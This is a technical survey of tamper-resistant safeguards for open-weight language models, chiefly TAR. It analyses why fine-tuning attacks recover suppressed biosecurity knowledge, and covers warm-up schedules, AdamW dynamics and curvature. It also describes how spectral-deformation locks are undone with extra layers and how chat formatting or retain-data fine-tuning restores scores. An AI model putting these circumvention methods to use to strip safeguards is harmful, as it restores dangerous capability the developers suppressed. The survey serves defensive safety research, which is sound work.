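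They traced the bias to a combination of noise and uneven curvature. In sharply curved directions, lowering the learning rate damps the noise and reduces the loss immediately. In flat directions, progress requires keeping the rate high for a long time. A short simulation captures the immediate gain from lowering the rate but misses the slower progress lost in the flat directions. On an artificial problem with 1,000 variables, a schedule optimized one step at a time reached a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, compared with 4.25 for a schedule optimized over the whole run. The one-step schedule was optimal when there was no noise or when curvature was equal in every direction.

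These figures don't transfer to tamper resistance, because Wu and colleagues were tuning learning rates to help training, while TAR adjusts weights to obstruct it. But uneven curvature would cause a similar problem. With plain gradient descent, an attack covers 96% of the distance to the minimum in 64 steps along a direction where $\alpha h = 0.05$. Where $\alpha h = 0.001$, it covers 6% in 64 steps and 63% in 1,000. A defender who simulates 64 steps would see almost no progress in the flatter direction, even if a longer attack made most of its progress there. This could explain why TAR sometimes fails late, though TAR's published results don't test this. Wu and colleagues also note that the bias disappears when the real run is as short as the simulated one, so it would not matter against an attacker who stopped after 64 steps.

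Differentiating through a longer simulation is also difficult. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), which concerns neural networks trained to act as optimisers, points out that gradients through long runs tend to explode or vanish. In the product of curvature factors above, 1,000 factors of 0.95 multiply to about 5 × 10⁻²³, and 1,000 factors of 1.05 multiply to about 1.5 × 10²¹.

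Researchers in that field often estimate gradients from random changes to the weights instead. One such method, Persistent Evolution Strategies, works through a long run in short segments, and *Celo2* (2026) explains that the method's estimates remain unbiased. But learned optimisers are small networks, and estimates from random changes generally get noisier as the number of weights grows, so the method may be impractical for a model with eight billion weights. It would be easier to borrow another technique, in which some researchers start with short simulations and gradually lengthen them, although lengthening them too quickly can make training unstable.

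### Comparing simulated and real attacks on an image encoder

A more direct way to judge a simulated attack is to compare the weights it reaches with those a real attack reaches. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) does this for a safeguard meant to protect artists' pictures. The artist adds an invisible change to a picture. Kang and colleagues trained part of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn pictures with this change into a high-contrast pattern, so that nobody could edit them faithfully. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder, which converts pictures into the model's internal format, to restore the originals.

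Kang and colleagues compared two versions of the defence. The short version simulated attacks of three or five steps. The long version also ran one attack per training epoch through all 3,602 training pictures and recorded the resulting change in the weights. It then added that change to the current weights before each short simulation. Both versions used the first-order approximation, so the long version did not have to differentiate through its long attack.

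The table gives the cosine similarity between each simulation's weight changes and those of a later real attack. A cosine of 1 would mean that the changes had the same direction, and two random changes to the encoder's 34 million weights would have a cosine of about 0.0002.

| Simulated attack | Cosine with real attack after 2 epochs | After 10 epochs | After 50 epochs | Distance moved, relative to real attack at 10 epochs |
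|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 0.252 | 0.168 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| One pass through the pictures | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.590 |

The short simulation matched the real attack's early direction slightly better than the long one did, but it moved only about 4% as far as the real attack had after ten epochs. The long simulation covered more than half that distance and matched the later direction better. When Kang and colleagues gave the long simulation the real attacker's objective, its cosine similarity to the real attack's direction rose to 0.258 at ten epochs and 0.163 at fifty. The same change made almost no difference to the short simulation.

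Kang and colleagues then measured protection by how much edits of protected pictures differed from edits of the originals. The original model, with no safeguard, scored 0.225. After 20 epochs of attack, the short version scored 0.107, slightly below a defence with no simulated attacks, which scored 0.118. Both had lost their protection within the first epoch. The long version still scored 0.622, and 0.495 when the researchers repeated the training.

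The longer simulation also needed a loss term that kept the attacked model's output away from the original picture. Without that term, the protection score fell from 0.622 to 0.161. As with TAR, the choice of loss mattered as well as the length of the simulation. The long version also reproduced ordinary pictures less accurately, at 25.7 decibels compared with 29.8 for the short version, or about 2.6 times the squared error. The protection score counts any difference between edits, including damage, and after 20 epochs of attack the long version's edits began to break down into shapeless texture instead of showing the intended pattern.

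This result is weaker evidence about language models than the large difference in scores suggests. The short simulations had at most five steps, so we can infer little from their failure about TAR's 64-step simulations. The long simulations may have been as long as the real attack. That attack used only 73 paintings, so its 50 epochs meant 3,650 pictures, about as many as one pass through the training set. If the batch sizes were the same, the study shows that simulating the full length of an attack helps, but not that resistance lasts beyond the simulated length. The safeguard also controls a response to marked pictures rather than a body of knowledge, and Kang and colleagues tested only one attack with fixed settings.

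The method of comparison is easier to apply to TAR than the scores are. A researcher could attack a TAR model and compare the weight changes after 64 steps with those after 500 and 1,000. If the early changes were much smaller or in a different direction, this would support the view that TAR's simulations are too short. If they closely matched the later ones, simulation length would be a less likely cause of the late failures.

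## Sharp loss around the released weights

Short simulations could explain why TAR's resistance runs out late in an attack, but an attack's success also seems to depend heavily on its first few steps. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and gradient norm while fine-tuning TAR's released biosecurity model. Two of their attacks, one with no warm-up and one with a 30-step warm-up, often failed. In both, the gradient was extremely large in the first steps and the loss jumped. In a third attack, with a 100-step warm-up followed by a falling learning rate, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

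Qi and colleagues "suspect" that the large gradients cause unintended large changes to the weights, which break the model. If so, TAR works mostly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. The curves fit this account but don't establish it, because the length of a gradient measures the slope of the loss, not how far the weights moved. It also doesn't measure sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves around given weights and which limits the size of a safe step. Qi and colleagues also changed two parts of the schedule at once. The longer warm-up probably removed the jump, since the learning rate began to fall only after step 100.

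### When a step is too long

The simplest case has one weight $\theta$ and the loss $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature and the minimum is at zero. The gradient is $h\theta$, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1 - \alpha h)\,\theta_k .$$

If $\alpha h$ is between 0 and 2, the weight gets closer to the minimum with every step. Above 2, each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. In a model with many weights, the direction of greatest curvature sets this limit. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves that a gradient step lowers the loss if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

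Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so the curvature limit is 100,000. The table shows what happens below and above this limit.

| Curvature $h$ | $\alpha h$ | Distance multiplied at each step by | Distance after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 90,000 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 110,000 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 6.2 |
| 150,000 | 3.0 | −2 | 1,024 |

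The loss grows with the square of the distance, so in the last row it is about a million times higher after ten steps.

A large gradient alone would not make the attacker's loss jump. On a long, straight slope, the gradient can be very large while the curvature is zero, so a longer step lowers the loss further. The jump is therefore better evidence of sharpness than the size of the gradient.

### What a warm-up can fix

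Suppose the curvature is 150,000 everywhere and the attacker raises the learning rate to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ over 100 steps. At first $\alpha h$ is only 0.03, and the weight moves towards the minimum. At step 67 $\alpha h$ passes 2, after which any remaining error grows. In practice some error always remains, because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. If the learning rate then falls along a cosine curve until step 1,000, $\alpha h$ drops back below 2 only at about step 450, too late to prevent the divergence that the warm-up postponed.

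A warm-up has a lasting benefit only if the curvature falls as the weights move away from their starting point. If the curvature had dropped to 50,000 by step 67, $\alpha h$ would never exceed 1 after that, and the attack would continue normally.

In Qi and colleagues' third attack, the learning rate reached its full value at step 100 and the loss kept falling. If training behaved like plain gradient descent, either the curvature was high at the released weights and much lower nearby, or it was never too high for that learning rate and something else caused the jump.

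TAR's training would naturally produce a small, sharp region. None of the biosecurity training attackers used a warm-up, so a region that made the first full-sized step destructive could defeat them all, whatever the loss looked like further out. An attacker who started with small steps would get past it. The sharpness would then be a form of overfitting to the training attackers rather than a competing explanation.

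### Why AdamW complicates this account

The attackers used AdamW, which scales its steps differently from plain gradient descent. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Leaving aside weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly, the change at step $t$ is

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

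where the hats mark a correction for averages that start at zero and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. At the first step $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\hat v$ is its square, so their ratio is 1 or −1. Each weight changes by about $\alpha$, and a gradient 1,000 times larger gives the same first step. Large gradients therefore can't by themselves cause the large updates that Qi and colleagues suspect.

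A first step of ordinary length can still do damage where the loss is sharp. To a second-order approximation, it raises the loss if the average curvature along the step exceeds

$$\frac{2 \times \text{mean size of the gradient per weight}}{\alpha} .$$

For a gradient of length 100 spread evenly over eight billion weights, the threshold is about 110, far below the 100,000 for plain gradient descent, because AdamW takes much longer steps. The threshold rises with the gradient, so if the loss jumps even when the gradient is very large, the curvature along the step must also be large. The jump therefore still points to sharpness under AdamW, though the argument is less exact than for plain gradient descent.

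### How an early spike could shrink later steps

With AdamW, a large early gradient could also cause a long delay. This is an inference from how the optimiser works, not a result that Qi and colleagues report.

Suppose the first gradient is $R$ times as large as all the later ones, which have size $g$. Writing $\beta$ for the decay rate of the squared-gradient average and ignoring momentum (the averaging of the gradient itself), the average at step $t$ is

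$$\frac{\hat v_t}{g^2} = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\beta^{\,t-1}R^2 + 1 - \beta^{\,t-1}}{1-\beta^{\,t}} .$$

With $R = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.999$, the average at step 100 is about 9,500 times its usual value. Each step is shorter than usual by a factor of the square root of that ratio, so step 100 is about 98 times shorter.

| Step | Steps shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 10 | 316 |
| 100 | 98 |
| 500 | 39 |
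| 1,000 | 24 |

If the later gradients all pointed the same way, 500 steps would move the weights about as far as 9 ordinary steps, and 1,000 steps about as far as 26. A similar attack undid LLMU, the ordinary unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps. A spike of this size could make a 500-step attack too short to undo even ordinary unlearning, and a 1,000-step attack about long enough. That would fit the timing of TAR's failures well, but the factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, and a smaller spike would cause a shorter delay.

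The inference also depends on the optimiser's settings. Qi and colleagues' table of attacks lists AdamW and the learning rate, but gives neither the decay rate nor any limit on the size of gradients. The default decay rate in PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, is 0.999. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, used PyTorch's standard AdamW settings in their attacks on TAR. Many training programs also clip gradients, scaling down any gradient above a set length before the optimiser uses it. Hugging Face's program does this by default. Clipping would remove much of the spike from the running average, so it may be one reason attacks on TAR were more reliable in that program.

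The success of the longer warm-up counts against the inference. A warm-up reduces the learning rate but does not affect the first gradient, which depends only on the released weights and the first batch. If that gradient is already enormous, it enters AdamW's running average under any schedule, and a longer warm-up should not have helped. The inference could still hold if the gradients become enormous only after the first full-sized steps have moved the model to worse weights. The sharp region would then cause the damage, and AdamW's shortened steps would slow the recovery.

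A researcher could record the gradient and how far the weights move at each step to test whether the early gradient spike shrinks later steps. If it does, the weights should move much less after the spike than they normally would at that learning rate. If they move a normal distance while the loss stays high, the delay has another cause. The recorded gradients would also show whether the spike occurs at the first step.

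### Condition numbers as a defence

Some researchers have tried to slow an attacker down by shaping the curvature deliberately. Their theory starts from the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The steepest direction limits the size of each step, while the flattest direction determines how many steps of that size the attacker needs. With a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest curvature, a classical result for gradient descent is

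$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta^{*}\rVert^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t}\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta^{*}\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is the minimum. For a condition number of 10, the right-hand side halves about every 7 steps. For 10,000, it takes about 6,900.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) turns this into a safeguard by training a model to have a high condition number on the harmful task. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the paper's experiments covered linear models and image models.

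The result assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. Neural networks don't generally meet this condition, since their loss is nearly flat in many directions and curves downwards in others. Nguyen and colleagues raise another objection, that the formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance and an attacker may do much better. For example, if one weight has curvature 100,000 and another has curvature 1, the condition number is 100,000. But if only the first weight is away from its best value, a single step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ corrects it. A high condition number therefore protects a model only if the attacker has to move the weights along the flat directions.

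Nguyen and colleagues therefore also derive lower bounds on the attacker's remaining loss. These bounds depend on the gradients along the attacker's path. The attack is reliably slow if the condition number is high and the gradients are small. Their method, BECON, trains for both. It penalises the drop in harmful loss that one small step would achieve, which pushes the released weights towards a plateau. It also widens the spread of curvature, using an estimate that takes little compute and is based on gradients from parts of each batch.

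TAR's released weights appear to sit where the loss is steep, the opposite of a plateau. On this theory, large gradients at the start could let an attacker make fast progress. But the theory covers only learning rates below the stability limit, so it doesn't apply to an attacker whose first steps overshoot. If the spike protects TAR, it does so through a mechanism the theory doesn't cover, and that protection disappears when the attacker takes smaller steps at the start.

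### Raising the curvature without changing the outputs

A developer can make a model almost untrainable without changing what it does. The workshop paper *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, calls this a "lock" on training and draws an analogy with the law on digital copy protection. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* develops the method, called SpecDef, and tests it at length.

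A model with two weights illustrates the principle. It multiplies its input by $v$ and then by $u$, so the output equals the input both when $u = v = 1$ and when $u = 0.001$ and $v = 1{,}000$. For a squared-error loss at an input of 1, where the model is already correct, the largest curvature is $u^2 + v^2$. Switching from the first pair of weights to the second raises this curvature from 2 to about a million, so the highest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent falls from 1 to 0.000002.

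SpecDef does this with a network's weight matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a chosen number and inserts a layer that cancels the change. Rosati and colleagues prove that the network's largest curvature is at least as big as a product that includes the enlarged singular value. The other factors in the product depend on the neighbouring layers and on how well their directions line up, so the guarantee can be weak for some layers.

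They took an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with its biosecurity knowledge suppressed and enlarged 25 singular values in each of five layers by a factor of 10,000. Every attack then diverged at all five learning rates tested, from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$. An attacker could use a lower learning rate, but computers store weights with limited precision, so below some rate the updates are too small to change the stored weights. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than about one point, even with a factor of a billion.

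This result is less useful as a safeguard than it sounds. Rosati and colleagues count a broken model as a successful defence, which is reasonable, but the lock applies to all data, so the model would also be hard to fine-tune for harmless purposes. A model protected with TAR, by contrast, could still learn some economics.

### What an attacker can undo

An attacker who knows about the altered curvature can reverse it. Rosati and colleagues show that spreading the stretching over $k$ layers reduces the largest singular value in each layer from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. A value of one million becomes 1,000 with two layers, 100 with three and 10 with six. If the defender squares $M$, the attacker can keep the same value per layer by doubling the number of layers.

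They tested this on a Llama model with one altered layer. One extra layer was enough to make the model trainable again after a multiplier of 100,000, two after a million and three after a billion. Undoing the change took more resources on a small model in which they had altered every layer. The attacker needed about four times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000 and about ten times as many for ten million. At ten million, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This could discourage somebody with little money or skill, but not a well-funded attacker.

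The result extends beyond SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues assume that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not amplify signals or their derivatives by much. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so any defence that relies on unlimited curvature is open to the same attack. They conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot protect against a capable attacker, although it may help prevent people from removing safeguards by accident.

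TAR was not built this way, and its curvature may be high for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. This difference doesn't protect it, because Qi and colleagues' attack succeeded without extra layers, needing only a learning-rate warmup.

### Is the loss around TAR's weights really sharp?

Rosati and colleagues also examined TAR and other existing safeguards, and their results only partly support the idea of a sharp region. The singular values of TAR's weight matrices are close to those of the ordinary Llama model, so TAR hasn't accidentally reproduced SpecDef's mechanism. The theorem shows that large singular values can force the curvature up, but it doesn't rule out high curvature when they are ordinary. Across the safeguards, gradients were often larger than usual at the start of an attack, as Qi and colleagues saw in TAR.

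The effect of the learning rate is harder to reconcile with sharpness. The table gives the average number of AdamW steps needed to reach 60% accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. TAR started at 29% and the unprotected model at 48%.

| Learning rate | TAR | Unprotected Llama |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | Not reached (31% after 510 steps) | 93 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 126 | 30 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 76 | 20 |
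| $10^{-5}$ | 66 | 20 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 66 | 10 |

In this test the lowest learning rate failed and the higher ones succeeded, the opposite of what we would expect if sharpness were the main obstacle. TAR still slowed the attacker by a factor of three or more, but without making any run diverge. The results also don't fit well with the report by Tamirisa and colleagues that TAR's resistance varied at unfamiliar low rates. The two groups used different attack data, which may explain some of the disagreement.

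Rosati and colleagues think existing safeguards make the loss unusually flat in the directions an attacker needs, so ordinary steps achieve little. This is nearly the opposite of a sharp basin. To test it, they used SpecDef as an attack, steepening the loss by enlarging singular values in 20 layers by a factor of only 10. Most of the safeguards then failed quickly. TAR's score averaged 51% after about 70 steps, up from 30% after 510, but the runs varied widely and at least one diverged. This was the weakest result among the seven safeguards, so the flatness explanation fits TAR least well.

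Optimisers that estimate curvature during training also gave mixed results. Sophia brought TAR to 62% in 86 steps at its lowest learning rate. AdaHessian diverged in every run on TAR, at all three learning rates, which happened with no other model in the comparison. Something about TAR does make training less stable than usual, at least for some optimisers.

Both accounts could be right, because curvature depends on direction. The loss could be steep in a few directions, which makes large steps risky, and flat in the directions that lead back to the suppressed knowledge. It would then have a high condition number, though TAR wasn't designed to produce one. The loss could also be sharp at the released weights and flat further along the attack, since TAR trains the attacked model to make nearly uniform predictions.

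Measuring the curvature of the loss directly would help more than further attacks. Researchers can estimate the largest curvature of a big model without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. They could do this at TAR's released weights and at several points along an attack, with and without a long warm-up, and repeat it on the model that had only Random Mapping. If the simulated attacks produced a sharp region, it should appear at TAR's released weights, fade within the first hundred or so steps of an attack, and be absent from the Random Mapping model. Until somebody makes these measurements, the sharp basin remains a plausible explanation for the well-documented instability at the start of some attacks.

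### MLAC and SOPHON

The evidence is much weaker for MLAC and SOPHON. Their developers did not report gradient norms or curvature during attacks, and Rosati and colleagues did not include either method among the defended models they attacked. The closest thing to a spike came when Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR with an MLAC-style loss and the attacker's loss rose briefly early on, but their model was far larger than MLAC's.

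MLAC's design gives some reason to expect no sharp basin around the released weights. Its simulated attacker learns to lower its learning rate after overshooting, so a defence that worked only by causing overshoot would soon have to withstand smaller steps. The protection also held when the test attacker searched over learning rates.

SOPHON's results look more like a plateau, since only optimisers that enlarge their steps where gradients are small recovered much of the task. The lowest learning rates did not restore the protected classifier's accuracy, although small steps should help an attacker leave a sharp region. This is not conclusive, because very low rates slow down any attack. But it doesn't support the idea that SOPHON works by making the loss sharp, and so far the evidence for a sharp basin comes only from TAR.

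## Gradient obfuscation and knowledge that remains

If TAR works by making the first steps of training unstable, the model could still contain the biosecurity knowledge, and TAR would only be blocking the usual way of recovering it. That would be gradient obfuscation, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the weakness in place. Testing this explanation requires checking both whether the gradients are misleading and whether the model still contains the suppressed knowledge.

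### Obfuscated gradients in image classifiers

The idea of gradient obfuscation comes from older research on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker finds these changes by computing how each pixel affects the classifier's loss and adjusting the pixels to raise the loss, usually over many small steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on blocking this process. Some passed pictures through operations that have no derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradients vanished or exploded.

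The adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by replacing the blocked operations with smooth approximations and averaging over the randomness. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

In those cases the design of the defence blocked the gradients. A model can also learn to block them during training, and the broader term "gradient masking" covers this. Only the learned kind could apply to TAR, because TAR doesn't change the model's architecture.

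### How training can weaken the simulated attacker

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found learned masking in classifiers trained against one-step attacks. A simple attack of this type moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that the gradient indicates:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big).$$

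Training lowers the classifier's loss on these altered pictures. The classifier can achieve this by getting every slightly altered picture right, which is what the developer wants. But it can also achieve it by bending the loss around each picture so that the gradient points to a harmless alteration. In that case

$$L(x_{\text{adv}}) \ll \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x'),$$

so much worse alterations exist nearby and the one-step attack misses them.

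The table compares an ordinary classifier with one of the same design that had trained against one-step attacks.

| Measure | Ordinary classifier | Trained against one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a one-step attack, relative to a multi-step attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step alterations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Errors on alterations made with its own gradients | 69.6% | 26.6% |
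| Errors on alterations made with another classifier's gradients | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The last two rows show the masking. An attacker normally does best with the target's own gradients, but another model's gradients worked better against the trained classifier. The trained classifier's gradients were also larger, so its loss had not become flat. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss curved sharply near each image. Some of the evidence suggests a similar pattern around TAR's released weights.

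They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which a classifier resists the one-step attack but fails against others. This classifier had also made the attack itself weaker, since the altered inputs the attack produced were easier to classify even for models without a defence.

The same loophole exists in MLAC, SOPHON and TAR, because their simulated attackers start from the weights that the defender is adjusting. TAR's first-order approximation leaves out how the outer loop's updates would change the attack, but this does not necessarily close the loophole. The classifier's training left out the same effect, because the sign function in the one-step attack has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and it still weakened the attack.

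TAR simulates 64 steps, which should make the loophole harder to exploit. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) describe the resistance from one-step training as only apparent, and note that multi-step training helps but takes a lot of computation. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the two that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, trained against multi-step attacks, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

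Giving the simulated attacker more steps doesn't help if it follows poor gradients throughout. One of the seven broken defences converted pixel values into a coarse code and trained against seven-step attacks. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30%. Adversarial training without the code kept about 50% accuracy. The code had therefore made the classifier less secure, because it weakened the attacks used in training.

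### Warning signs, applied to fine-tuning

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding gradients. Each needs some adjustment before it can apply to fine-tuning attacks.

**One step works better than many.** Many small steps should do at least as well as one large one, so if they do worse, the longer attack has got stuck. This comparison is not useful for fine-tuning, where a single step rarely achieves much. A closer equivalent is a restricted attack beating a freer one. Full fine-tuning can make every change to the weights that LoRA can, and many more, yet LoRA worked much better against TAR, which suggests that full fine-tuning was getting stuck. This evidence is weaker than in the image case, because LoRA also takes a different path through training and may do better for that reason alone.

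**Attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them.** The trained classifier in the table shows this sign. In a language model, the equivalent would be that the suppressed behaviour is easier to obtain without training than with it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised harmful compliance in TAR-trained models without any gradient-based tuning, in one test from 5% to 26%. They trained these models themselves, for refusal rather than to suppress biosecurity knowledge, and simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, so the result may not apply to the developers' own models. The analogy is also imperfect because image attackers choose from the same set of alterations with or without gradients, which makes their success rates comparable, while an attack without training is a different kind of attack. Its success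 shows that the harmful behaviour was still available, but not that the gradients were misleading.

**An attack without limits still fails.** Anyone who can change a picture without limit should be able to fool any classifier, and anyone with unlimited training should be able to teach a model any subject, if necessary by starting from scratch. SOPHON shows this sign quite clearly. Fine-tuning the protected classifier with the Momentum optimiser left its accuracy near chance, far below the accuracy reached by training from random weights. The network could learn the task, so the optimiser must have been stuck.

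The analogy with images is also weakest here. Athalye and colleagues argue that limits on an attacker's computing power are meaningless, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. But a tamper-resistant model is supposed to make attacks take longer, so obstructing the optimiser is a legitimate aim. The obstruction gives a false sense of security when the attacker can easily get round it, for example by changing the learning-rate schedule.

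**Random search finds what gradients miss.** This sign has no good equivalent here. Random changes to eight billion weights would almost never restore lost knowledge, so their failure is uninformative. Repeating an attack with the examples in a different order sometimes defeated TAR, but each run still followed the gradients. Those successes show that results vary between runs, not that the gradients were useless.

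**A larger limit does not help.** Image attacks should become steadily more successful as larger alterations are allowed. The closest equivalent for tampering is the number of training steps, because an attacker who saves the model along the way can't end up with a worse one by training longer. TAR shows this sign in some runs, where the attacker's loss levelled off and stayed there. In other runs the loss eventually fell, and a defence that only slows the attacker down would also produce a plateau. The learning rate is a poor equivalent, since a very high rate damages any model.

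The evidence suggests that TAR's gradient masking is partial and depends on the attacker's settings. After a long warm-up, the attacker's loss on TAR fell smoothly towards zero, so the gradients a short distance from the released weights must have been useful. Tramèr and colleagues found something similar with images. A one-step attack became much stronger when it moved each image slightly in a random direction before computing the gradient, because this moved the image out of the area where the loss curves sharply.

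### What the first TAR model still knew

The other half of the explanation is that the model still had some of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues tested the first biosecurity model released with TAR. With the standard WMDP prompt and scoring, it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers identify the chosen answer from the full response. The score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

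The developers traced this to the forget-set material in the first model's retain set. They trained a replacement model on cleaned data, and the chat format no longer raised the score.

The 45% is also weaker evidence of biosecurity knowledge than it appears. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. A model with no biosecurity knowledge could therefore reach 45% if it had learned to use patterns common in multiple-choice tests. The chat format may have restored that skill as well as knowledge, and the overall score can't separate the two.

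The replacement model had a different problem and often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions, including "What is microbiology?", and used an older language model, GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that GPT-2 would be choosing between at each point, so garbled text scores higher.

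| Model | Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3.8 |
| First TAR model | 5.0 |
| Replacement TAR model | 16.4 |

Cleaning the retain set therefore seems to have made the suppression more complete but much less selective. This makes the replacement model's low WMDP score harder to interpret, because a model that produces nonsense about all biology would score badly on biosecurity whether or not it still had the knowledge.

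Multiple-choice tests can hide this damage. The replacement model lost about 11 points on a general-knowledge test that requires only a letter for each answer, but its score on programming problems fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also became worse at refusing harmful requests on other subjects, complying with 18.8% of one set, compared with 4.3% for the original Llama model.

### Recovery from retain data

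Fine-tuning on biology text from the retain set largely restored the replacement model's WMDP score. This is stronger evidence than the chat-format result that knowledge remains in the model.

The contaminated retain data can explain the chat-format result, because training on it rewarded the first model for keeping some of the material. That result may therefore reflect a mistake in the data rather than a weakness of TAR. The recovery, however, happened in the replacement model, after the developers had corrected the mistake. The attack that produced it also trained on passages from the Pile, whereas the contamination was in a set of instruction-following examples.

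The recovery was also too large to come only from choosing the longest answer, which scores 46%. The unprotected Llama model scores about 71%, so an attack that restores most of the lost accuracy must raise the score well above 46%. If the attack text didn't contain the missing facts, the model must have retained them. Fine-tuning on general biology could have repaired its ability to write about the subject, and with it the ability to use those facts.

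However, the retain set contains a lot of related biology, and a higher multiple-choice score doesn't always mean more knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to suppress biosecurity knowledge further, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents drew the models' attention to biology concepts and so helped them exploit shortcuts in the test. A similar effect could explain part of TAR's recovery.

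One way to check is to score each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues built a 1,076-question version of WMDP that does this. If a TAR model fine-tuned only on retain data also recovered on that version, test-taking shortcuts would be a much less likely explanation.

Proof that the knowledge remained would not by itself show gradient obfuscation. Ordinary unlearning also leaves much of the knowledge in place, but attackers can easily use the gradients to recover it, which is why short attacks undo the unlearning. With TAR, the knowledge also seems to remain, but some attackers have trouble using the gradients to recover it.

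### Models that never learned the material

If the problem is knowledge that remains in the model, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the final phase. Scores on subjects outside biology did not noticeably drop.

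The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues used against TAR. The attacks included LoRA and full fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of harmful material. The Wikipedia test was easier to pass than the retain-data attack on TAR because most of the text was unrelated to biology.

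Filtering doesn't simulate attackers, so it can't overfit to them. But these results are not a direct comparison with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train. Their models also had less biosecurity knowledge to protect, because they stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the public biosecurity questions, about 20 points below Llama. They also used different versions of the test, designed to reduce the benefit of shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer.

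Filtering also failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with access to the summaries. The practical risk may be smaller than these results suggest, since anyone who can find the right document can read it without the model.

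### Why removing information is not a guarantee

A paper from October 2026 questions whether missing knowledge makes a model hard to retrain at all. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance by the time an attack needs. For an attack $a$ that starts from the released weights $\theta$, this is the first step at which the attacker's expected loss is at or below a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

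$$\tau(\theta; a) = \min\big\{\,t : \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_t)\big] \le \epsilon \,\big\}.$$

If the loss never gets that low, the time is infinite. For a family of attacks, the time is the shortest that any of them needs. A certificate is a lower bound on that time, in steps, calculated from the released model.

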